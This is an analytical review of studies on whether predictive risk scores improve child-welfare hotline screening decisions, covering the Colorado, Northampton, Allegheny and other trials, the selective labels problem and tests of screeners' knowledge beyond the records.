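*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* tested whether screeners notice wrong scores by comparing 11 senior screeners with 16 junior ones. The senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the launch. The junior screeners had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300. Another 49 temporary or occasional workers handled about a quarter of the referrals. All three groups saw similar mixes of understated, correct and overstated scores.

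Screeners' responses to wrong scores did not differ significantly by experience. Among unflagged referrals, those with an understated score were more likely to be investigated than those correctly given the same score, by 13.8 percentage points for senior screeners, 14.8 for junior screeners and 14.0 for the rest. These estimates are consistent with a difference between groups of a few points in either direction, but not a large one. The study also found no clear difference by experience among flagged referrals, though that sample was much smaller.

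Junior screeners followed the score slightly more closely than senior screeners did. Ten extra points on the score went with a chance of investigation that was 11 percentage points higher for junior screeners and 8 percentage points higher for senior screeners. Junior screeners were not noticeably worse at making up for the fault in the score.

This is mildly reassuring for agencies whose new staff have never worked without a score. But the junior screeners worked in the same office as people who had worked without one, and supervisors made the final decisions. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex referrals to experienced screeners, which could hide a difference in skill. An office where everyone, including the supervisors, had learned the job with the score might respond differently to a fault, and Allegheny's data cannot show how.

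## Does giving screeners the score improve their decisions?

Testing whether a score improves decisions requires comparing similar families whose screeners did and did not see one. The research on Allegheny's software fault could not do this, because every screener had a score, whether right or wrong. Two randomised trials have made the comparison and measured what happened to the children afterwards. Both found signs of improvement, but in different outcomes. Studies in three other counties found effects that were smaller or harder to interpret.

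### How the Colorado trial worked

Grimon and Mills ran their trial for 17 months, from November 2020 to March 2022, and analysed 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The first time someone reported a household, software decided at random whether the screening team could see its score, and the household kept that assignment for any later reports. When the score was hidden, a worker still opened the tool and typed "No Score" into the notes, so the routine was almost the same either way. The same workers handled both groups on the same days, so better staff or extra effort during the trial is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups.

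Teams already had access to nearly all the past records behind the score, so the trial tested the value of a quick summary more than that of new facts. Its main estimates compare families by whether a score was available, even if the team didn't look at it, so they probably understate the effect on teams that looked.

The randomisation had errors. An implementing partner's coding error overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. An attempted fix in March 2021 assigned siblings individually if the referral listed no mother, and showed the score for the whole household if any child was in the score group. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjusted for this by comparing sibling groups of the same size. Another 80 children switched from the control group to the score group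 partway through the trial. Even on the extreme assumption that these children had no harmful hospital visits, most of the main effect remained, though it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10).

### Measuring harm with hospital records

An agency's own files are a poor way to judge its decisions because the agency helps decide who is investigated and removed, so Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the referral because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for a problem that predates the referral.

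They combined the six counts into a harm index. If *x*<sub>ik</sub> is the number of visits of kind *k* that child *i* had, the index is based on

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}-\bar{x}_k}{s_k}$$

where the average $\bar{x}_k$ and the standard deviation $s_k$ come from the control group. They then rescaled the result so that the control group had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare kinds of visit more weight, so one visit for a deliberate injury raises the index by more than one ordinary emergency.

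A high index value is a warning sign but does not prove maltreatment, since children break arms by accident. The index also misses harm that never leads to a hospital visit, including much neglect.

### Less harm without more investigations

The average harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was available. A difference at least this large would appear about 5% of the time if the score had no effect (p = 0.046). All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the changes was statistically significant on its own at the 5% level.

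| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit, such as some for asthma | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
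| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

Together, the six declines are weaker evidence than they seem because the categories overlap. For example, a child who arrives by ambulance with a broken leg can count under both injury and high priority.

Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes before the trial, but not how they would combine them into an index. Because the p-value is so close to 0.05, another reasonable index could have put it on the other side of that threshold. They tried several alternatives, and most gave p-values of about 0.05. The simplest, which counted each relevant visit once, fell by 13% with a p-value of 0.10.

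The average effect of 0.05 standard deviations is small, but it seems to have come largely from preventing severe harm to a few children. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index was 1.5% without the score and 0.6% with it (p = 0.004). That worst 1% included most of the children diagnosed with maltreatment. However, it is only about 47 children, and Grimon and Mills did not preregister this test.

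Two other checks support the main result. Less urgent hospital visits did not fall, so families probably had not just become more reluctant to seek care. In 11% of cases assigned to the score group, workers tried to open the score and could not, and the children in those cases did about as well as the control group. Children referred in the last quarter of the trial showed no benefit, but the hospital records ended in June 2022, which left little time to observe one.

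These figures come from the February 2026 version of the paper. Earlier versions reported a 29% fall in injuries instead of 21%, so the 29% figure is outdated. Grimon and Mills do not explain the change, but they removed some children from the sample between versions, which may account for part of it.

The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that, which is cheap if it prevented even a few cases of serious maltreatment.

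### Which families did the teams investigate?

Teams screened in about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score. They were about as likely to investigate children with high scores as children with low ones, and seeing the score barely changed this. Grimon and Mills had reported in an earlier version of the paper that seeing the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate as scores rose (p = 0.098), but they withdrew that finding after discovering that it came from 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group that did not use the tool.

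If teams did not follow the score, it must have helped them in some other way. The best evidence that they made better decisions comes from the children they screened out. The agency did not investigate these children, so their later hospital visits mostly reflect how much danger they were already in. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had a score, though this estimate falls just short of statistical significance. This suggests that teams with a score were better at recognising which children could safely be screened out.

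Investigators' findings also suggest that the score improved teams' decisions. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they were sent to see, compared with about 6% when teams didn't have it. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to choose those with fewer worrying hospital visits in the previous six months for investigation. Teams with the score did not show this tendency, although neither group saw medical records.

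A rough calculation suggests that the true overall improvement could easily be smaller than the estimated 0.05. Teams screened out about 70% of children, so the improvement of 0.06 in that group accounts for 0.042 of the overall estimate. Because assignment was random, the total danger was about equal in the treatment and control groups at the start. If the screened-out children were in less danger than those in the control group, the investigated children must have been in more, by about 0.042 ÷ 0.3, or 0.14 standard deviations. Yet the overall result implies that the investigated children also ended up slightly better off than their counterparts in the control group. Investigations would have had to prevent all of that extra harm. They may have done so, but that is a lot to expect.

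Grimon and Mills suggest that teams judged how much good a visit would do as well as how much danger a child was in. This fits the results, but the trial did not measure how much a visit would help each family.

### Other counties reacted differently to high scores

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. The score went to supervisors at the investigation stage, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who had the score alongside the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services to them. Little changed for lower-risk children.

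Unlike the Colorado teams, these supervisors did more for the children with the highest scores. This may be partly because they work at a later stage, when they can respond with services or a placement. A hotline team can do little more for a high-scoring family that already has an open case.

Allegheny screeners' decisions also became more consistent with the score. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* summarises work by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University, who compared about 31,000 children on GPS referrals from before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The overall chance of an investigation rose by only 2 percentage points, but screeners sent low-risk children for investigation less often and high-risk children substantially more often. Allegheny's high-risk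 protocol, which makes a screen-in the default, may have contributed to this, whereas the Colorado county had no such rule.

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a western county where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. They conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to choose an informal assessment over a formal investigation more often. They found no such effect for high-risk families, and the effects faded over time even as teams opened the score more often.

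This evidence is weak because the county's time stamps were unreliable. After the tool's launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. Researchers would normally subtract any gap that existed before the launch, a method called difference-in-differences, but morning and afternoon sessions could not be told apart in that earlier period. The paper's summary says it uses this method, but its discussion of limitations says the method was impossible.

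The estimates also depend on whether the researchers define access as using the score or having it available. The screen-in rate for low- and medium-risk referrals was about 9 percentage points lower when the team had used the score. When the score was available, whether or not the team used it, the rate was about 4 points lower for low-risk referrals but about 5 points higher for those labelled high risk. Teams chose when to use the score, so the first comparison may partly reflect which referrals they were curious about. The second comparison avoids that problem but does not account for differences between mornings and afternoons.

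The tool's colours may themselves have had a small effect on decisions. Teams were more likely to investigate a family whose estimated risk was just high enough to turn the display from orange to red than a family just below that threshold.

Douglas County, Colorado, ran a randomised trial, which Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman reported in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three, write that investigations of high-risk cases rose slightly and that teams were no less willing to screen out low-risk ones. Grimon and Mills, citing an earlier version of the paper, add that discussions became slightly shorter.

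That trial could not show whether children were better off. The pandemic disrupted it, and it assigned the score to teams by the day rather than to families permanently. Many families are reported to the hotline again, so a family first screened by a team without the score could easily be screened by a team with it the next time. This made the two groups more alike and any benefit harder to detect.

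### Did later referrals and removals fall?

Baron and colleagues found fewer later referrals for maltreatment in Northampton when supervisors had the score. Services may have made homes safer, but part of the drop may have occurred because children in foster care no longer lived with parents whom someone might otherwise have reported. A rise in placements cannot settle the question, because it shows that supervisors acted on the score but not that each placement helped.

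In the Colorado trial, giving screeners the score did not clearly change later referrals, even though hospital visits fell. About 61% of the control group was referred to the hotline again, and the rate was 2 percentage points lower with the score, a statistically insignificant difference. Referrals from the police fell by 12.5% and those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, but both changes could be due to chance. Referrals are a noisy measure of harm because they depend partly on how often a family meets people who report. The trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals.

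In Allegheny, repeat referrals within six months fell for every risk group except the highest. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that the tool worked by sending investigators to the most endangered children, because the benefit should then have been clearest in the highest-risk group. Removals after an investigation also fell. The county treats this as a sign of better screening, although investigating riskier families would ordinarily make removals more common.

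The Stanford evaluators used CPS referrals as a comparison group, since state law requires the county to investigate them regardless of the score. Later referrals rose in that group, which strengthens the case that the handling of GPS referrals had improved in some way. But CPS and GPS referrals concern different kinds of allegation, and the period with the tool included the first year of the pandemic. The county had also changed other policies and cannot separate their effects from the tool's.

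Haim and Vaithianathan's figures on later referrals contradict each other. One of their analyses links use of the tool to 3 percentage points fewer re-referrals within two years, but another shows a re-referral rate of 51% without the tool and 56% with it. They also found that removals within 75 days rose from 0.13% to 0.36% when teams used the tool, but those rates represent only about 10 and 16 children.

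### Racial gaps

Grimon and Mills found that, among children in the lower half of the risk range, teams without the score were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. When teams had the score, this gap almost disappeared. A low score may have led teams to question an impression of danger that the family's history did not support.

The trial included only 170 Black children, though, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. In a group that small, one decision changes the rate by about 4 percentage points. The test that Grimon and Mills preregistered showed a smaller reduction that was not statistically significant. Across all scores, the rate for Black children fell by about 13 percentage points, which was not statistically significant either.

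They also compared gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income. The estimated gaps shrank by 55% to 82%, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a significant result for the four gaps taken together (p < 0.01). This was the second finding they withdrew. A command in their statistics software had gone wrong because variables in the four analyses shared the same names.

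In a September 2023 summary that predates the correction, Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists the Colorado reduction in hospital gaps as statistically significant. The department's own evaluation estimates that, for GPS referrals, the tool and the policies around it removed 32% of the gap between Black and white children in investigations and 92% of the gap in opened cases. The 32% reduction was not statistically significant. For CPS referrals, which the tool did not affect, the gap in opened cases shrank by only 15%, so a general change in county practice is a less likely explanation for the 92% reduction.

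In Northampton, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. None of these results supports the fear that showing people a score must worsen disparities, but the evidence that it reduces them is weaker.

### What did the score change in the discussion?

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the notes that Colorado teams typed during their meetings. They used a topic model, a program that groups texts by subject, to sort notes from about 11,000 referrals into 131 topics. They then tested whether they could predict from the topics which teams had seen a score. The AUC was about 0.55, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the discussions had changed a little.

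The topics were hard to interpret, so the researchers also counted words chosen to fit their theory. They expected that teams given a score built from family history would be freer to think about what that history left out. Words about siblings and custody appeared for 59% of children without the score and about 63% with it (p = 0.059). Words about time or urgency appeared for 65% without the score and about 69% with it (p = 0.039).

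This evidence only weakly supports the theory. "Prior" and the abbreviation for "history" counted as words about time, so some of the increase may be talk about past referrals, which the score already includes. A team that mentions them more may be counting them twice. The tool also listed a score for every child, which could have led the note-taker to write "older child" or "sibling" more often without anyone thinking harder about those children. The notes also don't show how much weight the team gave each factor they mention.

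The second part of their explanation is that they expected a summary of the records to help most with complex referrals, where a team had a lot to work out. They tested three signs of this.

| Sign of a complex referral | Share of children | Change in harm index with the score | Change for all other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes contain a question mark or a word such as "unclear" | 52% | −0.10 | 0.00 |
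| Discussion lasted at least 15 minutes | 27% | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Recent hospital visit of a worrying kind | 16% | −0.32 | 0.00 |

The pattern is striking because the three signs rarely occur together. Having the score did not change how often notes expressed uncertainty or discussions ran long, so the table compares similar kinds of referral. But children whose referrals showed these signs also had more harm to begin with. The score cannot reduce hospital visits among children who would never have gone, so almost any improvement would appear mainly among the complex referrals. The figures fit the theory that the score saved mental effort, but they would look much the same if it had simply helped teams find children in danger.

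Seeing a score may have affected decisions mainly by reminding teams to consider the family's past, whatever the number was. This explanation is less likely because the control teams also opened the tool and recorded that they had no score, but Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they cannot rule it out.

The transcripts from Douglas County are more direct evidence, and they show much less influence. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because important details were missing. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues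 handling the open referral. Across all the transcribed referrals, scores and decisions were not significantly related.

Timing may help explain why the two Colorado counties differed. In Grimon and Mills' county, teams saw the score before their main discussion, so it could affect which questions they asked. In Douglas County, teams saw it afterwards, when it could mostly confirm or challenge a conclusion. This explanation is a guess, because no trial has compared the two orders. An agency could run one at little expense.

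### How the studies compare

| Study | Who saw the score | What else they could see | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills, Colorado | Hotline teams, before the main discussion | Call summary and past records | Less hospital-recorded harm, no more investigations |
| Baron and colleagues, Northampton | Supervisors at the investigation stage | Standard case records | More placements and services at the highest risk, fewer later referrals |
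| Haim and Vaithianathan, western county | Hotline teams, in morning sessions | Call summary, past referrals, criminal and court records | Fewer low-risk investigations, fading over time |
| Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, Douglas County | Hotline teams, after a first discussion | Call summary, past referrals, criminal records | Slightly more high-risk investigations, effects on children unclear |
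| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | Screeners, once the referral was complete | The caller's account and linked county records | More high-risk and fewer low-risk investigations, fewer later referrals |

The two larger trials are fairly good evidence that a score can improve decisions. Workers used the score in different ways and the researchers measured different outcomes, so the trials are weaker evidence that the benefit would be the same everywhere. Only the Colorado result is based on records from outside child protection, so a second trial with hospital data would be more useful than another study of how often screeners agree with a score.

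The developers took part in some of this research. Vaithianathan helped evaluate her own tool in the western county, and her research centre gave Grimon and Mills the scores for their trial and the record of which families were in each group. Grimon and Mills did not build the tool, and they registered their plan in advance, took their main outcome from hospital records and published corrections that weakened their findings. Allegheny County commissioned its evaluation from outside researchers but wrote the summary itself. Neither Vaithianathan nor Putnam-Hornstein co-wrote the Northampton study, and Eiermann and colleagues state that no one on their team helped develop the Douglas County tool.

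## When screeners and the model disagree, who is right?

The trials show that a score can improve a screening office's decisions on average, but they don't show whether any particular override was right. The answer depends partly on what the screener was trying to achieve and partly on whether the screener had seen the score. The score probably predicts removal better than screeners do on their own. But when teams in the Colorado trial saw a score of 20 and closed the referral anyway, the children later experienced only slightly more harm than the average child in the trial.

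### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a family scores 19 and the screener closes the referral. To judge that override, we would want to know what an investigator would have found, but nobody visited the family. Courts seldom remove a child before an investigation, so an agency sees removals almost entirely among families that screeners chose to investigate, either on this referral or a later one. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from.

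In an invented example, 1,000 families have a long history of referrals and 1,000 have none. Screeners investigate 600 of the families with a history but only 100 of those without one, because when there is no history, the call has to be alarming before they act. The table shows how many families would have a child removed if an investigator visited.

| | Screened in | Screened out | All families |
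|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 120 of 600 (20%) | 20 of 400 (5%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |
| No history | 30 of 100 (30%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 48 of 1,000 (5%) |

The agency never sees the figures for screened-out families. Overall, families with a history are nearly three times as likely to face removal. But a model trained only on screened-in families would estimate the risk at 20% for families with a history and 30% for those without. It would then apply the 30% estimate to every new family without a history, when their true risk is about 5%. The estimate is too high because the model was trained on families with alarming calls and has no input for how alarming a call was.

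De-Arteaga and colleagues state that a model trained only on screened-in referrals (*D* = 1) estimates *P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)*, but its developers want *P(Y = 1 | X)*.

A standard correction gives extra weight to the kinds of family that screeners rarely investigate. Here it would count each of the 100 investigated families without a history ten times, to represent all 1,000. The estimate would still be 30%, because screeners picked those 100 for something that is not in the records. The correction also needs at least a few investigated families of every kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that screeners may be confident enough about some kinds of referral to close them every time, which would leave no investigated families of those kinds.

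A developer could instead count every screened-out family as "not removed". The model would then learn rates of 12% and 3%, which at least puts the two groups in the right order. But the model would most understate the risk for the families that screeners tend to screen out. Real data are somewhat better than the data in this example, because callers report many screened-out families again, and an investigation may follow within the two years that the models cover.

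### Investigations change what happens next

Hospital records cover every child, whether or not anyone investigated, so they fill in the missing outcomes. But they cannot show what would have happened under the opposite decision. Suppose a family scores 3, the caller mentions a loaded gun, and an investigator persuades the parents to lock it away. If nobody gets hurt, the low score looks right and the screener overcautious, even though the investigation may have prevented an injury.

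Removal can mislead in the other direction, because an investigation can itself lead to removal and so make the decision to investigate look right. Some overrides, such as those made on legal grounds, are not predictions.

### What if the score had decided alone?

The Colorado trial had no group in which investigations were decided by score alone, because state law would not have allowed it. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what such a rule would have done. They ranked the children in the control group, whose teams had no scores, by the scores the teams would have seen. Under the hypothetical rule, teams would investigate the top 30%, which matches the share they actually investigated.

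The table shows the assumptions about each child's harm. The percentages are rough estimates based on the finding that teams without the score investigated about 30% of children at every risk level.

| | Rule would screen in | Rule would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Team screened in | About 9% of children: use the actual harm | About 21%: assume the child would have done just as well without an investigation |
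| Team screened out | About 21%: assume an investigation would have reduced harm by a fixed amount | About 49%: use the actual harm |

For children whom only the rule would have investigated, the estimated harm is

$$\max(y_i - R,\ H)$$

where $y_i$ is the child's actual harm index, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and *H* is the index for a child with no relevant hospital visits. Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for *R*.

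These assumptions favor the score. An investigation is worth *R* if the rule chose the child and nothing if the team did. The rule therefore cannot do worse than teams without the score, however poor its choices, so the exercise is informative only when it compares the rule with teams that had the score.

Those teams did slightly better than the rule for any benefit below 1 standard deviation and about as well for larger ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A benefit of 1 standard deviation would be very large, since children who entered foster care during the trial had a harm index only about 0.5 higher than other children.

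Grimon and Mills conclude that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but on harm to children the two are more fairly described as statistically tied. A tie is still a good result for the teams because the assumptions favour the automated rule, though less than they appear to. *R* is the same for every child, and fewer than half of the children in the trial had any hospital visit after their referral, so most had little or no recorded harm to prevent. The worst 1%, however, had harm between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above average, so an investigation that protected one of them could be worth far more than 1 standard deviation.

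The calculation is also not very sensitive, so the score could be a good deal better than the teams at finding children in danger and still show no clear advantage. Grimon and Mills tested a rule that would require perfect foresight, investigating the 30% of children who went on to have the most harm. An investigation would have to reduce harm by more than 0.5 standard deviations for even this rule to do better than the teams that had the score. About two-thirds of the children whom teams investigated would not have been on the rule's list, so it would send investigators to a different 20% of all children. A benefit of 0.5 standard deviations for a fifth of the children lowers average harm by 0.1, which is barely outside the margin of error around the trial's own effect.

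Estimating who would be investigated takes fewer assumptions than estimating harm, because it does not depend on what an investigation achieves. Following the score alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did. The extra investigations were not accompanied by a larger estimated reduction in harm for either group.

### What if a high score had forced an investigation?

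An agency could keep its screeners but require an investigation above a certain score, much as Allegheny's high-risk protocol does by default. This would affect only the high-scoring children whom screeners would otherwise screen out, so Grimon and Mills looked at how much harm those children suffered in the trial.

Among screened-out children with a score of 20, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had no score, and about 0.1 above when it had one. The estimated difference was 0.46 (p = 0.070). Teams investigated about the same share of high-scoring children with or without the score, so they must have been closing different referrals. All of these referrals scored 20, so teams must have used the call, details in the records, or both to choose which ones to close.

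This is the trial's best evidence that screeners who override a high score can be right. It also suggests that a mandatory investigation would have added little when teams had the score, though it might have helped a good deal when teams didn't have it.

The argument assumes that the harm to a screened-out child shows how much harm an investigation could have prevented. A visit might have prevented only some of that harm, or might have helped a neglected child who never went to hospital. A group with an average of 0.1 could also include a few children in severe danger, whom a mandatory rule is meant to catch.

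The result could also be partly luck. It covers one of twenty score levels, and if the tool had no effect, about two in twenty such comparisons would still give a p-value below 0.10. But the top score was the natural one to examine, because any mandatory rule would start there.

The trial offers no similar check on the opposite override, when a team investigates a child with a low score. The investigation may affect whether the child is later harmed, so a good outcome could mean either that the child was already safe or that the investigation helped.

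### A county where the score looked better

Haim and Vaithianathan, however, found that screeners' decisions in a western county did not predict which children would be removed from home over the next two years, and that a policy based on the model's score would have done better.

This is a poor result for the screeners, because investigations can lead to removals, which should have made their choices look more accurate. That advantage may have been small, however, because about half of the children were referred again within two years, which gave another team the chance to investigate.

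Screeners also make more than a yes-or-no decision, because formal investigations and family assessments both count as screening in. The rates below come from Haim and Vaithianathan's estimates for referrals where the tool was not available.

| Predicted risk | Formal investigation | Family assessment | Total screened in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9.3% | 36.5% | 45.8% |
| Very high | 22.5% | 11.8% | 34.3% |

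Screeners were more than twice as likely to order a formal investigation for the highest-risk children as for the lowest-risk ones. But they ordered so few family assessments for the highest-risk children that they screened in fewer of them overall than of the lowest-risk children. Treating every screen-in as the same prediction of removal would therefore understate how well these screeners recognised risk.

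The overall gap of 11.5 percentage points falls to about 6 after accounting for the type of allegation, the reporter, the child's race and whether the family already had an open case. A team might reasonably see less need to visit a family with an open case, even if a court later removed the child.

### Does the choice of outcome explain the conflict?

Haim and Vaithianathan judged both the western county's screeners and the model by removal, which favored the model because its developers had trained it to predict removal. Hospital harm is a more neutral test, because neither the model's training data nor the agency's decisions define it.

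The choice of outcome cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the Colorado trial, higher scores were also associated with more hospital harm, so the score is still of some use when researchers don't count removals.

Much of the conflict comes from comparing the score with different screeners. Screeners in the western county made most of their decisions without the score. The data begin more than a year before the tool's launch, and even after the launch, teams used the tool for only 36% of the children in one of the main samples. The favourable Colorado results are for teams that had the score.

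Colorado teams without the score also did poorly on a hospital-based measure of harm. Grimon and Mills predicted each child's harm index from family history, earlier hospital visits, demographics and basic referral details. Without the score, teams screened in children whose predicted harm was slightly lower than that of the children they screened out, by 0.04 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. When teams had the score, the screened-in children had slightly higher predicted harm, by about 0.03 standard deviations. So in both counties, screeners without the score did not reliably pick out the children at higher risk according to the available data. They may have been responding to something in the calls, which neither study could measure.

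Neither study could settle the matter by judging the same decisions against both kinds of data. Haim and Vaithianathan used only child welfare records, and the Colorado trial had both kinds of data but too few removals.

An experiment with Allegheny data shows more directly that the outcome a model is trained to predict matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 46,544 referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county's screeners had a risk score. They trained one model to predict removal and another to predict whether the screener would investigate, giving both the same records. They took the screened-in referrals that each model ranked highest and checked how many led to removal, to services for the family, or to a finding that the allegation was true.

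The model of screeners' decisions was substantially better at finding referrals that led to services or a confirmed allegation, but much worse at finding removals. This suggests that screeners were responding to needs that a model of removal tends to miss. But agency staff decide who gets services and which allegations to confirm, and they may share the screeners' views. The comparison also covers only screened-in referrals, so it too has a selective labels problem.

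Together, these studies make it likely that a rule based only on the model's score would predict removal better than screeners who work without the score. They do not show that children would be safer under such a rule than with screeners who can use the score.

As a compromise, Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams investigate every family labelled high or very high risk unless they give a reason not to. This rule would have covered about 35% of the children teams screened after the launch. The Colorado results suggest that it would add little where teams already use the score well, but it could matter more in a county where they often do not open it. Teams would still need a legal basis besides the score for each investigation. Haim and Vaithianathan accept this, and think a team's judgement is most useful when a new referral changes what is known about the family.

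### Testing for knowledge outside the records

Researchers can look for screeners' private knowledge by comparing families with identical model inputs. If screeners know nothing relevant beyond those inputs, their decisions should not help predict which of these families will come to harm.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Rohan Alur and colleagues proposed a formal test for whether a person is using information that a model lacks. The test pairs cases with the same or very similar inputs and randomly swaps the human judgements within each pair. If the real judgements fit the outcomes better than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the person was probably using such information.

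Suppose researchers find 40 pairs of children with matching records. In each pair, the screener chose one child, and exactly one child later came to harm. A screener with no extra knowledge would choose the harmed child in about 20 pairs, and would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in 30 or more.

At a hotline, the decision to investigate can affect the outcome used to judge who was right. An investigation that leads to a removal can make it seem that screeners knew something they didn't, and one that prevents harm can make a correct suspicion look wrong.

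Looking at harm from before the referral avoids this problem, since no later decision can change it. Grimon and Mills found that among children who scored 16 to 20, Colorado teams without the score tended to choose those with less earlier harm, by 0.24 standard deviations. Seeing the score removed that tendency but did not reverse it. Choosing children with more hospital visits before the referral would have suggested that the teams had learned something relevant from another source.

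By this measure, teams showed no useful private knowledge even when they had the score. The measure is limited, though, because children who score 16 and 20 have quite different records, and a call can reveal a new danger that has not yet put anyone in hospital. The results for children scoring exactly 20 are more encouraging, because teams with the score distinguished between children whom the score ranked equally. But they could have done so using records that the model weighs badly, so this does not prove that the useful information came from the call.

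### What agreement among screeners can show

De-Arteaga and colleagues instead look for expertise in referrals on which nearly all screeners would make the same decision. These are difficult to identify because agencies record only one screener's decision for each referral. The researchers therefore train a model to predict the decision from the records, and keep the referrals for which it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%.

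A confident prediction could still reflect the habits of one person. If a single worker covers most night shifts and always investigates a certain kind of call, the model will learn that habit. Influence functions can be used to check for this. They are a mathematical shortcut for estimating how a prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more. The Allegheny analysis treated a prediction as a sign of agreement among workers if several of them shared the influence and at least 80% of it pushed towards the predicted decision. It also accepted predictions that no single worker could noticeably shift.

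They then trained a new model, using screeners' decisions as labels where screeners seemed to agree and removals as labels elsewhere. This gives the model labels to learn from even when screeners close every referral of a certain kind and nobody sees what an investigation would have found. In Allegheny, the new model was considerably better than the removal model at finding referrals that led to services or confirmed allegations, and about as good at finding removals.

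However, this method does not detect what screeners learn from calls. If the records alone predict a decision with 95% certainty, the caller's account can rarely have changed it. The method therefore probably leaves out the referrals where the call mattered most. Its results support the idea that screeners share useful judgement about the records, including aims that removal does not capture.

Agreement can also come from a shared prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with simulated decisions about real emergency patients. When half of the simulated experts turned away every woman, adding the experts' decisions raised the AUC from 0.795 to 0.816. When all of them did, the AUC fell to 0.602 because the method could not detect that their shared judgment was wrong.

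### Connecting overrides to calls

A direct test of screeners' private knowledge would need the call, the score, the decision and a later outcome for the same families. Grimon and Mills had everything except the calls, and did not use the teams' notes to explain individual overrides. Notes are an imperfect substitute for the calls, since a team leaning towards a decision may mostly write down facts that support it.

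Other researchers have studied the calls more closely, but for far fewer families. Kawakami and colleagues observed only seven calls that led to a recommendation made with the score, and Eiermann and colleagues' transcripts cover 207 referrals. If about 2% of children are later removed, as in the Colorado trial, a sample of 207 referrals would include only a handful of removals.

An agency that keeps its call recordings could run a larger study. People who knew neither the score nor the decision would rate how serious each call sounded. Researchers could then check whether those ratings explained the overrides, and whether they predicted later hospital visits among screened-out children with the same score. If the ratings explained the overrides but did not predict the visits, screeners would probably be giving too much weight to how serious a call sounds.

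## Does it help to tell screeners what the model cannot see?

Screeners who misjudge which facts a score already includes may ignore a useful score or count the same fact twice. Telling them what information the model lacks could help, but the closest experiments, which used house prices, product sales and job applicants, had mixed results.

### Pricing houses with an incomplete model

Holstein and colleagues asked 664 people in the United States to guess, with help from a model, what houses had sold for. They recruited partly through social media groups for home buyers and property investors, so that some participants would have experience. Everyone received $6, and the most accurate 10% received another $6.

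Participants saw eight facts about each house and the model's predicted price. The researchers had withheld three of the eight facts from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's material and finish. This reduced the model's accuracy from about 81% to 70%. The missing facts implied a higher price for half of the houses and a lower price for the other half, so nobody could do well by always guessing above the model.

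Each person priced 12 houses for practice and learned the true price after each one, then priced 12 more without feedback. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group got no notice about the model's gaps. Before the practice round, the second group read a notice that listed the three missing facts. The third group read the same notice at the start and again beside every house, with the three facts highlighted in yellow.

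| Notice about the missing facts | How much closer people came to the true price than the model did |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

People beat the model by $17,841 on average, but neither kind of notice made a statistically significant difference to overall accuracy. The estimated effect of repeated notices was an improvement, so a modest benefit is still possible. Nobody priced the houses without the model, so the experiment cannot show whether using it made people more accurate.

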